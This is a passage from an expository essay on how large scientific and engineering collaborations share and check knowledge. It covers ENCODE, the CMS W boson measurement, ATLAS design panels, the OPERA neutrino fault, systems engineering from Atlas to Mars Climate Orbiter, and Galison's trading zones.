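People also have to keep the formats usable. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli studied the curators who run biological databases for *Data-Centric Biology* (2016). She describes how data "travel" from the laboratory that produced them to researchers with quite different questions. Curators make this possible by choosing labels that help these researchers find the data and by recording how the original researchers obtained them.

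Curating a shared vocabulary takes judgement. Specialists in flies and in plants may use one word for two processes, or two words for one, so a curator has to understand both fields well enough to notice. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, also gives each entry a code for the kind of evidence behind it, so biologists can treat a laboratory experiment differently from a computational prediction. Curators have to keep revising such vocabularies as biological knowledge changes. If Leonelli is right, many standards that seem to coordinate laboratories by themselves depend on people whose work the users rarely see.

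### What does "functional" mean?

ENCODE, short for Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, began in 2003 and aimed to find the parts of the genome that do something. Its laboratories followed common protocols. To find where a particular protein attaches to DNA, for instance, they had to test the antibody used to detect the protein and repeat the experiment. They could then combine more than 1,600 data sets from 147 cell types.

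In *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome* (2012), the consortium reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the genome. It counted any stretch of DNA that took part in at least one of the measured biochemical events in at least one type of cell.

In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues attacked the claim that 80 percent of the genome is functional. They argued that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection has kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood. Similarly, proteins stick to a great deal of DNA in ways that may make no difference to the organism. By their estimate, selection preserves less than 10 percent of the genome. If 80 percent were functional, at least 70 percent of the genome would have to be functional yet somehow immune to harmful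 mutations.

ENCODE researchers led by Manolis Kellis replied in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014) that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence each pick out different DNA and can each miss functional elements. Evolutionary comparisons, for example, can overlook elements that are new or specific to humans. They also said their maps of biochemical activity mattered far more than any provisional estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

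That is a reasonable defence of the maps, which other biologists use all the time, but it largely gives up the 80 percent figure as an answer to Graur's question. The laboratories had agreed in detail on how to measure activity, but they could all have followed the protocols perfectly and still got the headline claim wrong, because Graur objected to the step from "active" to "functional", which no laboratory's protocol covered.

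## How does a particle-physics collaboration reach a result that no member can check alone?

Dan Graur could challenge ENCODE's 80 percent figure without repeating any experiments, but no physicist knows enough to check the measured mass of a subatomic particle alone. That would require understanding a detector as big as a building, the software that turns its signals into particle tracks, and the theory that predicts what those tracks should look like.

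ATLAS and CMS are the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the proton collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Their 2015 joint paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass has more than 5,000 authors. CMS has about 3,000 members, according to IFLScience's *Physicists express huge relief as W boson mass matches expectations*. ATLAS had grown from 414 members to more than 3,000 by the time *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) described how its members designed the detector. CMS members sign all of its papers after a year of membership, so most authors of any one paper did not do its analysis.

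### From a collision to a number

*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports a mass of 80,360.2 MeV, with an uncertainty of 9.9 MeV. (An MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton's mass is about 938 MeV.) Catalogues list 2,378 authors for the published version (Chekhovsky, Hayrapetyan and colleagues, 2026). The core group had 30 people from 10 institutions, according to IFLScience, and needed nearly a decade, according to Fermilab's *New results from the CMS experiment put W boson mass mystery to rest*.

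The W boson carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. It breaks up almost at once, sometimes into a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) and a neutrino. Because the neutrino escapes the detector unseen, physicists have to infer the W's mass from the muons' sideways momentum, whose distribution peaks at about half that mass.

An automatic filter called the trigger keeps collisions that seem to contain an energetic muon travelling apart from other particles. After stricter selection, the team had 117 million collisions, about 89 percent of which contained the decay they wanted.

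They then had to measure the muons' momentum very accurately. A magnetic field bends each muon's path, and the more momentum the muon has, the less its path bends. If the calibration were wrong by one part in 10,000, the mass would be wrong by about 8 MeV, nearly as much as the final uncertainty. The team used another particle, the J/psi, to correct for small errors in the field, the positions of the sensors and the amount of material the muons pass through. Physicists already know the J/psi's mass, so the mass calculated from the two muons it decays into should match it.

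To infer the W boson's mass from the muons, the team simulated more than four billion W bosons and the detector's response to them. The simulation relied on other physicists' calculations of how W bosons form and how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The team sorted the real muons into 2,880 groups by momentum, direction and charge, then found the mass at which the simulation best matched those groups. The fit also adjusted about 4,000 other quantities that nobody knew exactly. It ran on TensorFlow, which Google wrote for machine learning, so the result also depends on the work of people outside physics.

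The team kept the answer hidden from themselves until they had settled every procedure. The software added a secret random number between −500 and 500 MeV to the mass. Without this offset, an analyst who expected 80,353 and got 80,400 might hunt for mistakes, find one that brought the answer down to 80,360, and stop looking. With it, the analyst might see 80,612 and couldn't tell whether a correction moved the real answer closer to the expected one.

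The team also tested the method on the Z boson, a relative of the W whose mass physicists know to within 2 MeV. The Z can decay into two muons. The team treated one muon as if it were an unseen neutrino and measured the Z's mass from the other, as they planned to do for the W. Their result was within 6 MeV of the accepted value, with an uncertainty of 14 MeV. This tested most steps of the analysis together, though it could easily have missed an error of 10 MeV. It also couldn't show whether the team had correctly allowed for the unwanted collisions that make up 11 percent of the W sample, because the Z sample contains hardly any.

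### The arithmetic of trust

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig used a physics paper with 99 authors to explain epistemic dependence. None of the 99 could have produced the evidence alone, and some couldn't have followed all of it. Hardwig thought philosophers had to accept either that people can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the group knows it and no single member does. He later stressed that scientists have to trust their colleagues' honesty as well as their competence.

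When a result depends on many steps, trusting competent people to do each one isn't enough. Suppose there are 100 steps, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If someone checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, which the team then fixes, each step is wrong only once in 1,000 times. The chance that all 100 are right rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

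| Checking | Chance that a step ends up wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| One check that catches nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| The same check, but blind to half of all errors | 0.55% | 58% |
| Two independent checks that each catch nine in ten | 0.01% | 99% |

The third row is more realistic. Checkers who learned from the same textbook, or who use the same faulty cable, will miss some mistakes every time. Adding more of them helps very little, so a collaboration gains more from people who would make different mistakes. The sum also leaves out errors that don't belong to any single step, such as a mismatch between two correct pieces of work. Only something like the Z test, which runs many steps together, has much chance of finding those errors.

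### Three thousand reviewers

By CMS's own account, first published in 2011, an analysis starts in a working group, whose coordinators decide whether it should go ahead. When they think it is ready, the analysts present it to the collaboration and answer questions, sometimes heated ones. A committee of about three other members then examines it in detail. The analysts freeze their documentation and give everyone two weeks to read it before the talk at which the collaboration approves the physics. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on a draft, and a final group reads the whole text before it goes to a journal. ATLAS has similar documents, and slides from CERN describe internal notes that should contain enough detail, down to file names and software versions, for another member to repeat the analysis.

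Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows one analysis along this route, a search by Hannsjörg Weber and his colleagues for collisions that produce three heavy bosons at once. They dealt quickly with the committee's questions. But when the draft went to the whole collaboration, comments from physicists in other specialities showed that readers could misinterpret the results. The analysts hadn't noticed this because they already knew what they meant, and they spent another month on the paper.

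Those readers could contribute because they were physicists who understood part of the work, like the people in Polanyi's chains of overlapping knowledge. But they found a problem with the wording, and it is much less clear how often thousands of part-time reviewers find a wrong number.

The W boson gives reason for doubt. In 2022 the CDF collaboration, which had worked at an American collider, reported a mass of 80,433.5 MeV with an uncertainty of 9.4 MeV. CDF had also hidden its answer during the analysis. The CDF and CMS results are 73 MeV apart, more than five times their combined uncertainty, so at least one collaboration almost certainly made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty, and its reviewers missed it. Dumé (2026), in *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, says the CMS result refutes CDF's. Most other measurements agree with CMS, as does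 the value theorists derive from other data. But a second experiment can only show that something is wrong, without telling CDF's members which step to check.

### Who knows the mass of the W?

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing physicists at CERN, took the second of Hardwig's options. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she compares a large experiment to a colony of bees. In her account, the experiment, meaning the people together with their detector, has replaced the individual physicist as the one who knows. She noticed, for example, that the person who presents a result at a conference need not have worked on it. The collaboration may choose someone who is looking for a job and needs to be seen.

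She thinks talk holds the experiment together. Members constantly tell each other what their group has done and how the equipment behaved, in meetings, over lunch and on the bus into town. She calls this an "uninterrupted hum of self-knowledge" and compares it to consciousness. By the time a committee votes on a major decision, everyone has often heard enough to regard one option as obvious. She concedes that the comparison with bees has limits, because a bee can't survive outside the colony, whereas a physicist can get a job elsewhere.

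Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, accepts most of Knorr Cetina's description but not her idea that the experiment itself is a new kind of knower. He compares the experiment to Hutchins's navigation team. He argues that we can call the whole system of people and instruments cognitive because it produces knowledge, and still say that only the humans in it know or decide anything. No physicist can produce the result alone, but they can all learn it in the ordinary way. Giere doesn't think there is a fact of the matter here, only better and worse ways of describing science.

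In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Krist Vaesen objects that this position isn't stable, using the Hubble Space Telescope as an example. If only a human can turn the telescope's data into knowledge, then the human alone does what the whole system was supposed to do, which is the individualist picture Giere wanted to replace. Vaesen says Giere could avoid this by allowing that instruments produce knowledge, or by adopting a less demanding idea of knowledge. Vaesen would keep the individualist picture until somebody shows that either move explains more about science.

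This works well for one astronomer looking at an image, but less well for CMS, where people also share the job of deciding whether the data justify the conclusion. Someone who can vouch for the map of the magnetic field may have no idea whether the model of the proton is sound. Vaesen allows that the human side might be a group, but then the individualist has to explain how the group reaches its verdict.

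*Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022) offers a way to explain such a result without treating the collaboration as a superorganism. It distinguishes sensible reliance on other people from knowledge that belongs only to a group. A scientist can know something partly by taking a colleague's word for it, provided she has good reason to think the colleague is reliable and she would notice an obvious error. A CMS member who has seen the Z test and knows how the review works seems to meet these conditions, so she can know the mass of the W even though she couldn't check it herself.

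Settling who knows the result wouldn't explain how the members' separate work came to fit together. Toon (2014) points out in *Friends at last* that an account like Hutchins's can describe how a group carries out a calculation, but not why the group does that calculation or represents the problem in that way. At CERN, people made many of those choices when they designed the detectors.

### Arguing over a detector

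The ATLAS collaboration has no chief executive. When Tuertscher and colleagues studied it, its members came from 175 institutions in 38 countries and were bound only by an unenforceable memorandum. Nobody could order an institute to give up its favourite design or understood enough to know which design was best. Much of the technology didn't exist yet. The detector is 45 metres long, and its builders couldn't test it until they had assembled it in a cavern 100 metres underground.

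In 1993 the collaboration set up panels to choose between rival designs for each main part. Supporters of each design had to hand over their documents, and their rivals looked for weaknesses and sent them what one scientist called "nasty questions in writing". Members working on other parts could read everything and join in. The panel for the calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, found that the two sides had based their simulations on such different assumptions that nobody could compare the results, so it waited for tests on prototypes.

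People who spend a year or two criticizing each other's designs learn a lot about them. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge, in which specialists' knowledge overlaps in many small ways but no one understands everything. This differs from having a few central generalists, because everyone remains a specialist who also knows something about a few neighbouring parts, usually those that could cause trouble for their own.

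At the end of 1994 the groups agreed on provisional interfaces and began working separately. The interfaces soon needed changing. The main magnet turned out to be too expensive and risky, so the collaboration reduced it from 12 coils to 8 and narrowed the space inside, which left only 90 percent of the original room for everything else. A task force moved some electronics and cables into new gaps between other parts. The cables then picked up electrical noise from nearby power supplies. Shielding the cables solved the noise problem, but the extra material got in the way of particles heading to the calorimeter.

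Overlapping knowledge also helped ATLAS members catch a problem with the plan for cooling the innermost detector. Engineers wanted to use a slurry of ice and water because it removed heat well. People working on other parts of ATLAS knew enough about the plan to see that a leak could harm their own equipment. The reviewers proposed a different system, which also used less material.

One group worked differently at first. The panel for the muon spectrometer, the outer part that tracks muons, listened to presentations without questioning them much and barely explained its choice. The losing teams revolted, and the collaboration threw out the recommendation. Tuertscher and colleagues later compared this group with the calorimeter group:

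| | Calorimeter | Muon spectrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Design tasks delayed by unexpected technical problems | 9% | 14% |
| Average delay of design tasks | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |

Tuertscher and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect from such a comparison. There were only two groups, and a muon spectrometer may be harder to build. The records of delays start in 1997, and by about 1998 the muon group's arguments had given it nearly as much overlapping knowledge as the calorimeter group had. A lack of overlapping knowledge could therefore explain its later delays only through earlier choices. The measure of how much each group justified its decisions is also rough, since it relies partly on words such as "because" and "therefore" in the group's documents. The story of the ice is better evidence than the table, because it shows who knew what and how they used that knowledge.

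### A loose cable

A surprising result can also come from a faulty connection that everyone believes is working. In September 2011, OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, had arrived some 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Physicists at both ends had timed them with clocks linked to satellites. Most physicists assumed there was a mistake, because nothing should travel faster than light, but nobody outside the collaboration could say where it was.

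OPERA had analysed its data without seeing the answer. That autumn it repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The new test ruled out one possible source of error, the spread of arrival times within a long burst, but it used the same clocks and cables.

Early in 2012 the collaboration announced that it had found an optical fibre not fully plugged in. The fibre carried the satellite time signal to the detector's main clock. The bad connection delayed the signal, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in the rate of a clock, had a smaller effect in the other direction. Members of OPERA and a neighbouring experiment, LVD, then found independent confirmation in their old data. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes pass through both detectors, and the difference between the two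 recorded times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and shifted back when OPERA fixed the fibre.

Somebody had to follow the signal from the satellite receiver to the detector to find the fault, because neither device was broken and a specialist testing either one would have found nothing. Somebody also had to realize that OPERA and LVD, though built for different purposes, had been timing the same muons for years and could be compared. People searched that hard only because the result was unbelievable. Had the same cable shifted a number nobody had firm expectations about, OPERA might well have published it without much trouble. Physicists' expectations therefore sometimes help reveal a fault, even though hiding the answer during analysis protects a measurement from being biased by them.

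### Procedure or understanding?

The collaboration combines most pieces of the work through standard procedures. Thirty people could use the work of thousands because the detector produced data in a standard form, the software behaved in known ways, and other experiments had published the masses they needed. They didn't have to meet the people who built the magnet. Physicists in different specialities also communicate in a mixture of each other's technical languages, so they have much less to explain.

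Understanding matters most when somebody has to decide whether a procedure fits the case, as in the W measurement. When bunches of protons cross in CMS, about 25 collisions happen almost at once, and the software has to identify which one produced the muon. The collaboration's standard rule for this is almost always right when a Z boson decays into two muons, but the CMS Collaboration found that it picks the wrong collision for between 1 and 5 percent of W bosons. The team was using Z bosons to work out corrections for the Ws, which is only safe if the software treats both alike, so they replaced the rule. Anyone who had kept it would have been following the approved procedure, and the Z test probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the rule works for Z bosons.

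## What do systems engineers do to make the parts of a large programme fit together?

Members of a particle-physics collaboration mostly coordinate their work alongside their main jobs, while builders of aircraft and spacecraft employ systems engineers specifically to do this. A systems engineer on a space telescope may not design any of it, but has to make sure that the mirror, the computer and the radio work together, at a weight the rocket can lift and a price the agency can pay. Space agencies need such people because nobody can reach a spacecraft on its way to Mars to fix a loose cable.

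### Why experts on the parts weren't enough

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories were using the term "systems engineering" in the 1940s, but the discipline developed mainly in the American missile programme of the 1950s, whose history Stephen Johnson tells in *The Secret of Apollo*. Before the Second World War, the army could buy an aircraft from one firm and fit guns and radios to it afterwards. Missiles couldn't be built this way because a rocket engine shakes the whole vehicle at a wide range of frequencies, breaking joints and damaging electronics. The effect also changes as the tanks empty. Experts on structures, engines and electronics each understood only part of the problem.

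In 1954 the US Air Force hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the engineering of its Atlas missile without building any of it. The firm's scientists, working with others, found that a blunter nose cone could weigh 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. Because a lighter cone needs less fuel, and therefore smaller tanks and fewer engines, the weight of the whole missile fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000. Each pound cut from the nose cone took about 63 pounds off the whole missile. A nose cone specialist could have designed the lighter cone, but someone had to know how much lighter it would make the rest of the missile.

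Johnson contrasts the Apollo programme, which reportedly employed 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors and 200 universities, with the European rocket Europa. Different countries built Europa's three stages. ELDO, the organization in charge, couldn't award contracts or direct the technical work, and its member states gave it as little data as they could. When the German and Italian teams first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. Every flight with more than one working stage failed, and interface problems caused all but one of those failures.

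ELDO's lack of authority can't be the whole explanation, because nobody could give orders at ATLAS either. But ATLAS members let their rivals read their documents, whereas ELDO's members were protecting their national industries from one another.

### From requirements to tests

Systems engineers begin by turning what the customer wants into requirements that separate teams can work on. *The Art and Science of Systems Engineering* (Ryschkewitsch, Schaible and Larson, 2009), a guide written for NASA, gives the example of an astronomer who wants to understand how newborn stars relate to the clouds around them. Engineers can't build anything from that goal until systems engineers restate it as an instruction to observe 1,000 stars with each of four instruments, every five months for two years.

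The systems engineer then divides each requirement among the parts. Suppose a satellite has to locate whatever it photographs with a typical error of no more than 100 metres. The engineer might allow 60 metres for errors in the camera's direction, 40 for the satellite's position, 30 for the height of the ground and 20 for the clock. If these errors are independent, they combine like this:

√(60² + 40² + 30² + 20²) ≈ 81 metres

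That leaves 19 metres to spare. Halving the clock team's error would reduce the total by only 2 metres, while cutting the camera team's error from 60 metres to 50 would reduce it by 7. The clock team can't see this from its own work, so it could easily spend a year on an improvement that hardly matters. Ryschkewitsch and colleagues advise dividing a requirement so that every team needs about "equal sweat" to meet its share, and dividing it again if one team runs into unexpected trouble.

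The teams also have to agree on how their parts will connect. By the early 1960s, systems engineers were recording these agreements in interface control documents, which specify details such as the diameter of a ring, the voltage of a supply or the units in a data file. In the American crewed programmes, committees drawn from all the organizations involved worked out the interfaces between the spacecraft, the rocket stages, the launch site and mission control.

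These agreements are useless if somebody later changes a part without telling the others. Configuration control is meant to prevent this. Engineers keep one official description of the design, and anyone who wants to change it must first find out which other parts the change affects and what it will cost. The Atlas programme began with little configuration control. Ramo-Wooldridge's staff often persuaded contractors in conversation to change a design, and the official record soon stopped matching what the contractors were building.

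The crew of Apollo 13 nearly died because a design change didn't reach everyone it affected. In 1962 North American Aviation ordered oxygen tanks from Beech Aircraft that would run on 28 volts, and Beech ordered safety switches for them from a smaller firm. In 1965 North American told Beech to adapt the tanks to the 65-volt supply at the launch site. Beech did so but forgot to tell the switch maker, and nobody at the companies or NASA noticed.

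Three weeks before the flight, the ground crew couldn't empty one of the tanks normally, so they boiled off the oxygen with its heater. A switch should have turned the heater off when the tank became too warm, but the higher voltage welded the switch shut. A technician had instructions not to let the temperature go above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, but the gauge couldn't show anything higher than 85. The tank reached about 1,000 degrees, the insulation on its wires cracked, and the tank exploded on the way to the Moon. Someone could have passed on the new voltage without understanding spacecraft, but it would have taken a little understanding to realize that a gauge stuck at 85 for hours might mean something was wrong.

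Engineers use a chart called an N² chart to find the connections that need an agreement. It has a row and a column for every part, and each box shows what the row's part passes to the column's part. Here is a simplified one for a spacecraft that steadies itself with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the spacecraft one way by spinning the other way.

| | Solar panel | Reaction wheels | Thrusters | Navigation |
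|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | – | Twist from the pressure of sunlight | | |
| Reaction wheels | | – | Signal to fire when the wheels spin too fast | |
| Thrusters | | Push that lets the wheels slow down | – | Change in speed from each firing |
| Navigation | | | Course corrections | – |

The chart grows quickly as parts are added. With 100 parts there are 4,950 possible pairs, the same number as among 100 people. If the engineers arrange the parts in ten groups of ten that connect only as groups, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total. That is a tenth as many, but the 4,500 pairs of parts in different groups still exist. The engineers have to make sure that those parts affect each other only through the agreed connections between groups, which is possible only if the design is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

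A chart of the interactions between parts can miss one that matters. The American probe Ranger 6 failed as it approached the Moon. Investigators traced the failure to propellant that had burned outside the rocket's first stage three days earlier and shorted some exposed pins on a connector for ground equipment. The connector was wired to the spacecraft. An engineer filling in a chart would probably have left the box for stray flame and the probe empty, if the chart had included flame at all.

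Tests are meant to catch problems that the documents miss. Engineers shake individual components on vibrating tables, put larger assemblies in vacuum chambers, and finally run the whole system. Ryschkewitsch and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that the system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what people actually need. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements were wrong. Tests can also miss faults in functions they don't exercise. The safety switches in the oxygen tanks never needed to open on any Apollo flight up to the twelfth, so those flights didn't show whether the switches could open safely.

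### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mistake at one interface, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains what happened.

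The orbiter had its solar panel on one side, so sunlight tended to turn it, and the reaction wheels had to spin faster and faster to keep it steady. From time to time the thrusters fired to let the wheels slow down, which also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. After each firing, software on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and put it in a file for the navigators. The interface document required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds, which are 4.45 times larger, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by that factor.

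Each error was tiny. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so an impulse of one pound-second, or 4.45 newton-seconds, would have changed its speed by about 7 millimetres per second, but the navigators' software would have calculated 1.6. Ignoring gravity, that difference would put the orbiter about 14 kilometres off after 30 days. The thrusters were also firing 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators had assumed the orbiter would behave much like an earlier one with a panel on each side. The project had also planned to turn the orbiter over every day to cancel the twist, but its systems engineers later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

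For the first four months, the files had so many other faults that the navigators couldn't use them. Within about a week of getting usable files in April, they saw that something was wrong with the figures. But they could measure the orbiter's speed directly only along the line from Earth, and most of the push was at right angles to that line. They raised the discrepancy in emails but never entered it in the project's formal anomaly-reporting system, so nobody had to resolve it.

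As the orbiter approached Mars, the estimates of how close it would come kept falling:

| Time of estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The orbiter couldn't survive below about 80 kilometres. Members of the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but they hadn't prepared one and no longer had enough time. On 23 September the orbiter passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and the team never regained contact.

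### Would a stricter interface have saved it?

The interface document was already correct, so adding detail to it would not have helped. Somebody needed to check that the software followed it. A programmer who knew nothing about Mars could have run the software on one made-up thruster firing, calculated the answer by hand, and found that the two results differed by a factor of 4.45. The NASA board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. This routine check would probably have been the cheapest and most reliable way to save the orbiter.

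Someone with a wider view would have had about five months to save the orbiter in another way. It also calculated its own changes in speed, in the right units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Comparing those figures with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later they had the answer. People look harder once something has clearly gone wrong, as the OPERA physicists did after their neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, but the information about the orbiter was available before it was lost.

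Even with a complete set of interface documents, the navigators might not have known that the solar panel affected their work. In the chart above, the box from the solar panel to navigation is empty because the panel sends the navigators nothing, but it affected them through the wheels and the thrusters. With the right units, the extra thruster firings would have been much less dangerous, so the panel didn't doom the orbiter. But somebody who had followed the whole chain would have known that an obscure piece of ground software mattered a great deal and needed a proper test. The people working on it hadn't learned to treat it as critical. Somebody has to make that judgement because no organization has the resources to test everything thoroughly.

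The team running the mission had no systems engineers. For the next spacecraft, the board recommended an audit of the software's units and a mission systems engineer to link the groups. Adding that job title might not have been enough, since systems engineers had made the decision about the daily turn and nobody passed it on.

### How much depends on the engineer?

Johnson's history gives considerable support to the view that systems engineering is mainly a procedure that competent specialists can learn. Johnson defines systems management, the wider practice that grew out of the missile programme, as a set of organizational structures and processes. After ELDO's failures, European governments created a new space agency that borrowed heavily from NASA's methods, and it succeeded. If those methods had depended on a few gifted Americans, they probably wouldn't have worked so well abroad. But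 the new agency was also much better integrated than ELDO, so the borrowed procedures don't fully explain its success.

Michael Griffin, then the head of NASA, took a very different view in a lecture at Purdue University, *System Engineering and the “Two Cultures” of Engineering* (2007). He said that the discipline is about generalists and about "getting the right design". He compared control of requirements and interfaces to accounting, because a company needs accurate accounts but they won't turn a bad financial plan into a good one. He thought complex systems usually fail because of things they do that nobody intended, and that a systems engineer needs a feel for where to probe and what to leave alone. In *How do we fix Systems Engineering?* (2010), he asked why important systems kept failing even when their builders had done everything they thought the process required.

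Ryschkewitsch and colleagues largely agree. They compare the systems engineer to an orchestra conductor, rank intellectual curiosity as perhaps the most important quality, and say that processes and tools can't substitute for capable people. This isn't independent support, because Griffin contributed to their guide and parts of it repeat his lecture almost word for word. They did soften his claim that systems engineering is not about the details of requirements and interfaces, writing instead that it is "not only" about them. All of them are also successful systems engineers describing what makes a good one, and people in most professions would say that theirs takes talent.

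The engineer Jeffrey Grady (2011), in *Is System Engineering Overdue For a Fix?*, answers critics of the process by suggesting that perhaps engineers should try following it before they replace it. Mars Climate Orbiter and Apollo 13 support his view, since in both cases somebody skipped a step that the ordinary procedures called for, but Ranger 6 fits Griffin's description better.

The early Atlas programme suggests that good judgement isn't enough to make the parts of a missile work together. Ramo-Wooldridge had excellent scientists who considered the missile as a whole and had cut its weight almost in half. But the programme had discarded much of the air force's paperwork to move fast, and when testing began in 1956 and 1957, the missiles failed at an alarming rate. New technology caused some of the failures. The managers responded with exhaustive testing, tracking of components and formal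 control of changes. People who consider the whole missile can see the value of a lighter nose cone, but they need good records because they can't remember every voltage.

Griffin's remedy is to aim for elegant designs. Warwick and Norris, reporting on the debate for an aviation magazine, point out that he couldn't quite define elegance. They also interviewed Paul Eremenko, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who wanted to measure and minimize complexity but didn't yet know how to measure it. A manager choosing between two designs, or two engineers, needs something more definite, even if Griffin is right that some engineers recognize a good design when they see one.

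### Cost and schedule

If systems engineering works, programmes that do more of it should run over budget less often. Eric Honour, a systems engineer, collected data on this for his doctoral thesis at the University of South Australia. IfSE, a British professional body for systems engineers, describes the thesis as an analysis of 90 high-value projects and gives the main results. *Why Systems Don't Measure Up*, slides from Honour's firm Honourcode, adds figures for the best level of spending on systems engineering.

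| Share of programme cost spent on systems engineering | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 7% (about average) | 15% |
| 14.4% (the estimated optimum) | 3% |

On these figures, a programme with a planned cost of $100 million would cost $153 million with almost no systems engineering and $103 million with the best amount. Costs rise again beyond that amount, which IfSE puts down to "paralysis by analysis". Honour also compared systems engineering effort with delays. The slides cover two sets of programmes. The median programme took 20 percent longer than planned in one set and 10 percent longer in the other.

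The numbers come from a curve that Honour fitted to scattered points, and they don't show that systems engineering caused the savings. A well-run company may spend more on systems engineering and also choose better suppliers, hire better staff and make more honest estimates. A customer who cuts the systems engineering budget to 1 percent may be cutting everything else too. Honour's firm also paid for part of the research. The gap between 53 percent and 3 percent is so large that I expect a better study would still find some of it, but the evidence is too weak for a programme manager to treat 14.4 percent as a target.

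## How do specialists from different fields understand one another well enough to collaborate?

Specialists from different sciences may mean different things by the same word. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that when scientists adopt a new theory, familiar words such as "mass" can change their meaning so much that nobody can fully translate the old theory into the new one. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, noticed that this made everyday cooperation puzzling too. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals and conferences, and often disagree about what exists and how to prove it, so by Kuhn's criteria they shouldn't be able to understand each other.

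*Trading Zone*, an excerpt from Galison's book *Image and Logic* (1997), draws on anthropology to explain how groups with very different ideas can cooperate on a limited range of things. It describes peasants in Colombia who hide a banknote during a baptism, believing that the note receives the blessing and will later return to its owner, bringing other money with it. One of these peasants can still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because buyer and seller only have to agree on the exchange, not on what money is. Galison calls a setting like this a trading zone.

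Physicists did much the same in the early 1900s when they argued about the electron. Max Abraham thought it was a rigid sphere, while Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Both believed that its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, an idea Albert Einstein didn't build on. But all three accepted that they could test their theories by bending the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. When one set of measurements went against Lorentz, he conceded that he would have to give up his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he agreed that the result mattered.

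### From one number to a language

Linguists have studied the languages that develop where groups trade. A jargon is just a few shared terms. A pidgin has a restricted vocabulary and simplified grammar, and nobody learns it as a first language. If it expands and children grow up speaking it, it becomes a creole. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea traded pots for game using a simplified version of their language. Under British rule, police officers who often weren't Motu adopted and extended it, and people eventually used it in radio programmes.

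Galison thinks scientific fields can go through the same stages. His *Trading with the Enemy* (2010) gives an example from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians had spent decades counting different types of curves in a certain geometric space. They had found 2,875 of the simplest type and 609,250 of the next, and by 1990 two Norwegians had used a computer to count the third. Meanwhile, physicists working on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, had reached the same problem by a different route.

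| Group | Number of curves of the third type |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,682,549,425 |
| Physicists | 317,206,375 |

The physicists and the Norwegians could not follow each other's methods, but both could see that their numbers were different. The Norwegians then found a mistake in their program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

So two groups can find an error while understanding almost nothing of each other's work. But the mathematicians couldn't learn from the comparison why the physicists' method worked, or whether they could trust it elsewhere. To find out, the groups had to learn much more from each other, and they went on to write joint papers and discuss training students in both subjects.

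James Bjorken and Sidney Drell's 1960s textbook on quantum field theory shows what a scientific pidgin can look like. It has two volumes. The first gives experimenters rules for drawing diagrams of particle collisions and calculating how likely each collision is. The second gives theorists the proofs. For example, the first volume asserts that two electrons can't occupy the same state, while the second derives this from deeper assumptions. An experimenter could do difficult calculations with the rules alone, but someone who knew the whole theory had to choose the rules.

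### Radar and the bomb

In late 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a laboratory to develop microwave radar. Electrical engineers and physicists shared its first room, and by the end of the war it employed 3,900 people. The engineers' usual methods of calculation failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so energy radiates away from the circuit. Physicists could start from the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving the equations for each new pipe or cavity took far too much work.

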